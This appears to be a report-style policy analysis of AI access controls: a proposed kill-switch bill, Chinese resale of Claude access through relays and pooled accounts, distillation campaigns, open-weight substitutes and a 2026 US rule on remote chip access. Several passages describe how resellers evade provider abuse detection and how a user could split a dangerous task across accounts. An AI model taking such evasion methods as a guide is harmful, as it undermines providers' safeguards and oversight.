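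Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and that defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The government could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by an AI system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Fable's jailbreak would probably not have qualified under that description, because nobody had shown that it caused any harm. Export controls would presumably remain available for such cases.

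The bill would give the government a clearer legal basis and a milder option than a full shutdown, because officials could order a company to slow a model down. It would not help a company tell users apart, so a future order that applied only to foreign nationals would give the provider the same problem Anthropic had in June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for proportionate remedies.

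The bill, H.R. 9917, went to committee. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the next Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

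## Studies of unauthorised resale of AI access

Unauthorised resellers relay other people's requests to an AI provider through their own accounts, against the provider's terms. Most restrictions leave a model running for permitted customers, and a reseller can pose as one of them. The June shutdown of Fable was an exception, since it cut off everyone, including resellers. In China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models, people call a reselling service a "transfer station", and researchers also use the term "shadow API". Several studies describe the trade, but none measures what share of AI use goes through it.

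### Who supplies, relays and buys

The fullest description of the Chinese market is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026) by Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab. A customer's software sends its requests to the reseller's server abroad instead of to Anthropic. The server forwards each request under one of the reseller's accounts and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through Alipay or WeChat and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card.

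The reseller relies on merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers, and programmers who study how Anthropic detects abuse. It spreads requests over a pool of accounts and tries to replace each account before Anthropic flags it. Buyers include individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers who repackage the access for others.

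Hardly anyone runs the whole resale chain, which makes it hard to break. If Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, merchants still have other accounts to sell and customers still want Claude. Qian writes that a new relay can be running "within hours", but gives no measurements to support this.

Qian bases two claims at least partly on informal conversations. The first is that the buyers are professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists. The second is that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass identity checks on a reseller's behalf. The black market around Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises, is a precedent for this, with scans from Cambodia and Kenya selling for under $30. Recruitment for Claude accounts is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how common it is.

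Resale is also illegal in China unless the service has registered with the authorities and passed a security assessment. The customers' payments pass through two Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could probably disrupt the trade there more easily than Anthropic can by closing accounts. But most small resellers go unpunished, and Qian thinks the government has little interest in keeping Chinese programmers away from American models.

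### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

AI providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. According to Qian, resellers usually charge 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. Discounts range from 70 to 90 per cent.

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers in June. The cheapest reseller's median discount was 97.8 per cent. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard published the figures on a vendor's blog. They are advertised prices, so they don't show whether buyers got what they paid for.

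Chinese programmers call the business model "one fish, three meals", because a reseller can earn money from the same customer in three ways:

- **Cheap supply.** Resellers use free sign-up credit, other people's unused allowances, discounts meant for students or companies, and flat-rate subscriptions that they split among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many.
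- **Cheating.** A reseller can deliver a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or run up the number of tokens. The second can also happen by accident. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and a reseller that keeps switching accounts loses this discount.
- **Selling the logs.** Every question and answer passes through the reseller's server. Records of real programming work are useful for training other models, and several Chinese developers say the logs are where the profit lies.

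Qian says the systematic sale of logs has not been verified. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin do circulate openly, but they could have come from elsewhere.

### What buyers receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for resellers in the public code behind scientific papers. Among papers from two large conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called AI models over an API, 21 of them through a reseller. They then searched other code for the same server addresses, which led them to 17 resellers and 187 papers, most of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

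The team tested three of the 17, choosing popular ones that sold a wide range of models. It bought access to eight models from each and tested these 24 offers between September and December 2025. The models were made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the tests did not cover Claude.

To identify the model behind each offer, the researchers sent it a set of chosen questions and compared the answers with those of 60 known models. They call this fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 45.83 per cent, the closest match was not the advertised model. The individual results vary more than that figure suggests:

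| Closest match | Offers |
|---|---|
| The advertised model | 10 |
| The advertised model, but with unusually different answers | 3 |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 |
| An older or simpler model from the same company | 3 |
| A small open-weight model from another company | 4 |

The buyer seems to have received something inferior in seven cases. The four matches with a newer or larger model are harder to explain as fraud, although one of those offers cost about seven times the official price.

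The test can also misidentify the substitute model. Two services sold as GPT-5 matched a small open-weight model on the test, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics contest. A model that small should have done much worse, so the resellers may have been delivering a third model.

Zhang and colleagues checked the fingerprint on six services of their own, where they knew the true model. It was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest results. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 offers would be expected to fail by mistake. A separate statistical test, which asks whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. Results varied widely by reseller, with one failing 19 of its 22 comparisons and another only 7.

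The most alarming result was on medical exam questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through Google's own API but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. All three resale offers of this model had matched the right fingerprint, so the drop does not prove that the resellers substituted another model. The researchers suggest that the resellers saved money by cutting the model's reasoning time. That may not fully explain the drop, because DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before answering, got about 73 per cent on the same questions through its official API.

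The answers from all three resellers matched those from Google's version on between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent of the questions. Such similar rates point to a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier. The sharp drop in performance was also specific to one model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored about 80 per cent through one reseller and 79 per cent through OpenAI.

The study supports the claim that three popular resellers were unreliable in late 2025. Qian describes it more broadly, as an audit of 17 services, and cites the medical result as evidence of widespread model swapping. The three resellers' prices ranged from 0.29 to 7.25 times the official rate, so they were not the services that sell Claude for a tenth of its price. Price did not predict quality among the 24 offers, although a sample that small could reveal only a strong relationship.

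### Projects that live off free allowances

Many AI companies let people use a chatbot free of charge on a website or in an app. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that turns this free use into an API that other programs can send requests to. It cites one project that used a restaurant chain's customer-service chatbot to answer requests from programming tools.

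The researchers searched GitHub, checked about 5,000 code repositories, and used an AI model to trace how requests travelled through the more promising ones. Their final set, published in November 2026, has 513 projects with 1,588 routes to 64 AI services. They checked these projects and a sample of 100 excluded ones by hand, and found that two of the excluded projects belonged in the set. If the same rate holds for all roughly 4,500 exclusions, they missed about 90 projects.

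Of the 513 projects, 93 per cent dated from 2026. On 19.1 per cent of the routes, the software could choose or rotate among several accounts and so draw on several free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms of use were found, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or passing the service on to others.

The number of projects overstates the supply. Half had at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the top ten had 89 per cent of all stars. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of their creation, 110 had no further changes. The study covers only public code and does not measure users or traffic. It also leaves out the resale of paid access, so it cannot show how much of the market that Qian describes depends on free allowances.

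It does show that national restrictions are only one reason for such workarounds. The most common source of free answers was DeepSeek's website, which 105 projects used. Another 57 used the website of Qwen, also a Chinese model. Chinese users can reach both sites openly. Their developers were presumably trying to avoid fees and usage limits, a motive they would still have if the United States and its companies lifted every restriction on China.

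Some of the free services do not require an account, so an identity check on account holders would not stop this kind of resale. To stop it, the provider would have to end anonymous use, which would affect many ordinary visitors. Abuse is also common where people must sign up. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which the payments company Stripe suspected that 7.4 per cent of sign-ups at AI companies involved multiple-account abuse.

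### The 20,000-account network and the White House memo

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests from ordinary customers with requests meant for distillation. Anthropic also accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic does not say how much the two groups of accounts overlap.

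Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, synchronised timing and shared payment methods, exposed the companies. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. A reseller therefore does not always hide large customers whose requests are distinctive.

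Outsiders cannot check these findings against the underlying data, and the report gives no estimate of how many accounts escaped detection. Anthropic also has a stake in the findings, since it uses them to argue for export controls on chips.

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal department and agency heads a memo on the subject (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Defense One (2026) reports that the memo named no companies. The memo's figure is close to the one Anthropic had published two months earlier and may not be independent of it.

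The office promised to help American developers detect such campaigns and to encourage them to share information with each other, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

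Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House both treat the proxies as a tool of a few Chinese laboratories, when most of the trade serves ordinary programmers. This is a fairer criticism of the White House memo than of Anthropic, which reported that the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers with other customers. If Qian is right about the market, sanctions on a few laboratories would leave most of the trade intact.

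A network scan supports the view that the trade is large and scattered. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of the first group. Shutting down the relays at any one company would therefore leave most of them running. The number of relays is not the number of businesses, since one reseller can run many and a programmer can run one for private use. The increase may reflect more searching as well as growth.

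Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. The relays uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4. The researchers said this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the requests. Programming tools also send long files and get short answers back, so the imbalance is weak evidence of distillation.

### Pakistan's four patterns of evasion, applied to AI

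The ways in which Pakistanis got around blocked websites have counterparts here, but some work much less well against a provider that checks accounts.

| Way around the restriction | Blocked websites in Pakistan | AI provider's account checks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the lookup service | Worked where the ISP blocked only on its own DNS server | Useless, because the provider still refuses the account |
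| Encrypted tunnel | Hid the site's name from the filter | Hides the user's location, but not a bank card, phone number or passport |
| Intermediary | Supplied copies of pages or relayed requests | Relays requests through an account that works |
| Substitute | Other video and pornography sites | Chinese models and open-weight models |

VPNs still work for some people with the right documents and payment details. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment, but that Anthropic closes many accounts that meet the same conditions. Qian could still reach Claude from mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without having to show an identity document.

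Substitutes are plentiful, but many programmers in China do not want them. Academics and engineers there told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, and Qian put the Chinese models six to nine months behind. A reseller can switch its customers to a substitute without telling them, whereas Pakistani viewers who moved from YouTube to DailyMotion knew they had changed sites.

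Of these patterns, the use of an intermediary gains the most importance for AI access. An AI reseller has no equivalent of the stored web pages that Nabi tested. It must send each new request to the provider through a working account, so the provider has a chance to refuse each one. This should make resale easier to stop than the copying of web pages, provided the provider can recognise the account.

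Customers of an AI reseller also take a greater risk than VPN users, because the reseller has to decrypt each request before forwarding it. A Chinese firm that translates letters through a reseller gives every letter to a stranger, who can keep it, sell it or use it for blackmail. The reseller can also alter the answers, and Hou and colleagues cite research on intermediaries that do this and expose customers' login details.

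The provider can see the relay's address and the reseller's account but not the real user, so if it bans the account, it cannot tell whom it has cut off. Its content checks still work because the text of each request arrives as usual. But a person could split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over many accounts, making them hard to connect. Qian warns that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide this way. The argument is sound, but Qian gives no example of anyone doing so.

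### Whether leaky controls still raise costs

Qian argues that each new check has produced a market for defeating it. Phone verification led to trade in foreign numbers, and identity checks led to trade in faces and documents, much as China's Great Firewall created demand for VPNs. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company used a range of evolving detection systems and had worked to disrupt proxy networks. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which resellers exploited most. It also said it was sharing technical warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers.

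Both could be right, because a provider can hurt resellers without catching all of them. A reseller's cost depends on how much use it gets out of each account:

cost per dollar of use = cost of obtaining an account ÷ use before the provider bans it

Suppose, using invented figures, that an account costs a reseller $10 to set up and supplies $200 worth of answers before Anthropic closes it. The reseller pays 5 cents per dollar of use. If better detection closes the account after $50 of use, the cost rises to 20 cents. If an identity check then adds $30 to the price of each account, the cost reaches 80 cents, and the reseller can barely undercut Anthropic.

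Prices are therefore a rough test of whether the controls are working, and so far they support Qian's view. In June, two months after Anthropic's first identity checks, Lenhard still found median discounts of more than 94 per cent at the ten cheapest resellers. If those resellers were delivering the real model and making their money from access, accounts can't have been very expensive to replace. But some may have been delivering something other than the real model or making their money from the logs, and Anthropic was checking only some users.

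There is no sign of a decline since then either. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays an October report of rapid growth. In *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

Poor quality raises the price per genuine answer, but not by enough to cancel the discount. If a reseller charges a tenth of the official rate and only half of the requests reach the real model, each genuine answer costs a fifth of the official rate. The reseller stays cheaper as long as more than one request in ten reaches the real model. A hobbyist who can test a piece of code and discard it if it fails may be happy to accept unreliable answers at that price.

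A hospital could not accept a service that might get most medical questions wrong, and a company with secret designs could not safely send them through a stranger's server. For such customers, the restriction makes access harder, whatever resellers charge. It is therefore more effective against careful organisations, many of which have harmless uses for the model, than against people who don't mind the risk.

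The laboratories that worry Anthropic seem to have obtained adequate access to its models. They can test whether a reseller is delivering the right model, and they buy in bulk. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

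## Open-weight models and the US rule on remote computing

An AI provider's gateway can block access only to models that stay on computers the provider or its cloud partners control. Anthropic could shut off Fable worldwide in an evening because it had never published the model's files. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, so a customer who loses access to Claude can run an open-weight model instead, on its own or rented machines.

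Refusing API access therefore achieves less when open-weight models are nearly as good as the refused one. A regulator who wants to do more has to control the computers used to train and run such models. The US Commerce Department took a large step toward this in November 2026.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers often measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by how long ago the best closed models had the scores that the best open-weight model has now. In June 2026 Gordon put DeepSeek's V4, an open-weight model, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders, while Qian estimated six to nine months for Chinese models.

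On these figures, refusing API access delays people more than it stops them. Suppose that in June a closed model became able to find a new class of software vulnerabilities. With a gap of six months, an open-weight model could do the same by December. The delay still helps, because it gives software companies time to find and fix the vulnerabilities first.

The true gap may be wider for ordinary work. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in a low estimate, and developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests. Some programmers in China pay a reseller for Claude even though Chinese models are free or cheap, so they evidently find the difference worth the money.

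The gap between Fable and open-weight models may be narrower for dangerous work than for other work. Anthropic can make Fable refuse a request, but a person who has the files of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards through further training, so an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that refuses nothing than from Fable. In Anthropic's own tests after the June order, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers.

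Open-weight models are also cheap to use. Gordon lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50, about fourteen times as much. Most users pay a hosting company for each token, as they would with a closed model. But many companies can host the same files, so a customer refused by one can go to another.

Running a private copy takes more equipment. A model made up of a trillion numbers, called parameters, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs thirteen H100s, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. A hospital could buy those servers, and a small firm could rent them by the hour.

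### The market after the June order

The US order to Anthropic gave foreign customers a reason to look at open-weight models, since no government can withdraw a file that a customer already has. Two figures from the following days are not good evidence that customers did so, although they seem to show it.

The first is the share price of Knowledge Atlas, a Chinese developer better known as z.ai. Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the order. However, Gordon reports that the company had just released GLM-5.2, a new version of its open-weight model. The shares had also risen more than 800 per cent since January, so large movements were not unusual. Even if the order caused the whole rise, a share price reflects what investors expected customers to do, which may differ from what customers did.

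The second is a ranking by OpenRouter, an intermediary through which developers reach many companies' models. The four most used models on it came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, all Chinese companies. But the ranking covered the week of the order, and Anthropic did not cut off Fable until the Friday night, so most of that use came before the shutdown and cannot have been a response to it. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. The ranking does not count use by customers, such as banks, that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or Amazon.

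Better evidence would come from comparing the same customers' use of open-weight models before and after 12 June, with separate figures for customers outside the United States. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. There are only predictions and statements of intent, and they differ. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, told Gordon that the order would help Chinese open-weight models but also lead ambitious countries to build their own. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would replace one American closed model with another.

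### How Chinese companies came to rent chips they could not buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. For most of that time, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia's chips and rent them to a company in Shenzhen.

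*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre operator in Singapore, is one company suspected of this business. American officials also suspect it of passing on the chips themselves, which would have been illegal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already restricted chips that Chinese companies owned abroad. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they had obtained without the licence until further notice, but BIS did not define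 the term.

The first attempt to deal with renting was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, to identify their foreign customers and collect each one's name, address, means of payment, e-mail address, telephone number and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

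The department had not issued a final version when Joe Biden left office in January 2025. Donald Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the legal basis for the reports about training. The identity checks were based on an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021 and did not revoke, so the department could still legally finish that part of the proposal.

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried another approach through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups for chip exports and put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that it was also meant to limit China's use of data centres abroad. The rule did not cover open-weight models, presumably because a licence is of little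 use for a file that anyone can download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The idea of checking remote users survived in a narrower form. In January 2026, BIS published a chip rule in the Federal Register that made know-your-customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some export licences and required a list of remote users. These requirements covered only buyers who had applied for such a licence.

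### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which means that BIS takes public comments after the rule is in force, in this case until 19 January 2027. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, with writing the rule.

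A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence to export them, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States.

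"Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires sellers and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of these duties and explains that the rule also covers later changes of use. If an operator in Thailand first rents its chips to Thai universities and then to a Chinese company, it may need a licence for the change, even if it was not the original importer.

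BIS defines "significant" with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 990 × 16 = 15,840

The threshold is 12 million, summed across all the chips that serve customers from embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. BIS counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and balance work between them.

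| What Chinese companies rent | H100s | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | No |
| 47 copies in one data centre | 752 | No |
| 700 chips in each of ten separate data centres | 7,000 | No |
| 700 chips in each of ten linked data centres | 7,000 | Yes |

The threshold suits the rule's stated aim of preventing embargoed countries' companies from training advanced models on American chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so dividing the work among ten unconnected sites is difficult. The work of running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each copy can answer its own users without contacting the others. The rule therefore does little to stop a Chinese company from running an open-weight model abroad on a modest scale.

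Under the rule, a data centre that had already served such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips that are already in Malaysia, so it threatens to restrict the operator's future shipments. Sandvine's equipment likewise stayed in Pakistan after the company left. But AI chips age quickly, so future supply matters more to a data centre than it did to the PTA.

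The rule also requires a licence for all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. These are due monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one for the same chips.

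The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including the only US control specifically on model weights, which the government never enforced. US limits on where the chips can go, however, are now stricter.

### Whether selling a model's answers counts

None of the rule's main parts restricts who may use a model, so it does not apply the June order's approach more widely. But a data centre in Singapore that sells a model's answers to Chinese companies through an API is computing on their behalf. The rule's summary does not mention APIs, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether such sales count towards the 12 million.

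Selling a model's answers probably does not count as providing "compute", which usually means processing capacity that customers can use for their own programs. A company that buys answers never gets that control. BIS wants to prevent training, and most people who buy answers are not training anything, although distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes the distinction less clear. Wiley Rein also concludes that the new rule narrows, but does not entirely overturn, BIS's old position that remote use of software is not an export.

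Two arguments support the other side. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering computing provided "to or for" the listed companies, and translating a Chinese firm's letters is arguably computing for that firm. BIS also exempted commercial recommendation systems, the programs that suggest products or videos to customers. Running such a system is different from training an advanced AI model, so the exemption suggests that BIS thought the rule would otherwise cover some uses other than training.

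If selling a model's answers counted under the rule, BIS would have to say how to measure the computing power used to produce them. Suppose a company runs a model on 10,000 H100s and 5 per cent of the work comes from Chinese customers (invented figures). Those customers use the equivalent of 500 chips, which is below the threshold. But any of the 10,000 chips might process a Chinese customer's request, and together they provide about thirteen times the threshold.

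The question matters to foreign hosting companies that sell answers from open-weight models to Chinese app makers. It matters little to OpenAI and Anthropic, which already refuse customers in China, and it does not arise for a model running on chips that never left the United States.

### The case for control at the data centre

A data centre rule can affect open-weight models, the one substitute that a provider's gateway cannot affect, because their developers need computing power to train the next version. Many of these developers are Chinese. If they had to train with fewer or worse chips, their models might fall further behind those of American providers, and customers refused by those providers would then be at a greater disadvantage. This would take time and would not affect models that are already public.

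Large renters are also easier to identify than API customers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 760 of them cost about $1.1 million a month. Few companies spend that much, so an operator can reasonably check who owns each one before signing a contract. Anthropic, by contrast, had to find about 24,000 fraudulent accounts among its ordinary users. Because the threshold is high, the rule should not affect a Chinese-owned hotel that rents a few chips for its booking system, whereas Anthropic's ownership rule excludes the hotel.

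Finally, chips are physical goods that few companies make. Nobody can copy an H100 the way they can copy a model's files, and a data centre with thousands of these chips is hard to hide.

### Enforcement

Even so, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is over a million chips.

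Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records sending to China. This is mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many such servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, but the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too high for ordinary servers.

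The argument that a substantial trade exists is convincing. The estimate of its size, 1.5 gigawatts, is weaker because it also rests on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. A rule about rented chips cannot stop smuggling, although the licences for the five additional countries might make it harder.

Companies can also get around the rule legally. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad without exporting any chips. A company could also move its headquarters to Singapore, but this would work only if it had no ultimate parent in an embargoed country. An operator that rents out whole servers often cannot tell what its customers run on them, so it may have to take their word that a program is an exempt recommendation system.

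### Costs and other suppliers

Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone further than the rule requires. They have told smaller cloud companies that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese renters, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). BIS allows such rentals up to about 760 H100s per data centre, and Nvidia itself had objected only to customers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Like Anthropic in June, the sellers are probably refusing lawful business to avoid the risk of penalties.

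The disruption has been considerable. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Delayed business may still go ahead, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale, and the price of renting one fell about 7 per cent in a month, though the month began before the rule. American companies that need chips may benefit, because Asian data centres are now looking for customers in the United States.

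These figures show that the rule changed how sellers and banks behaved within three weeks, but they are not evidence that Chinese laboratories have less computing power. SemiAnalysis expects those laboratories to train in China and run their models abroad, which would fit the rule's high threshold.

China has threatened countermeasures, and its companies can also buy from Chinese chipmakers. Pakistan replaced Sandvine with a Chinese supplier and got a more advanced filter, but Nvidia is harder to replace. Shah told Gordon that Chinese companies have "their own silicon and their own software" but are behind the leaders because of export controls. In the short run, a Chinese laboratory that loses its rented chips will probably have to accept slower or fewer chips. In the long run, its orders from Chinese chipmakers help pay for better chips, over which the United States would have much less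 control.
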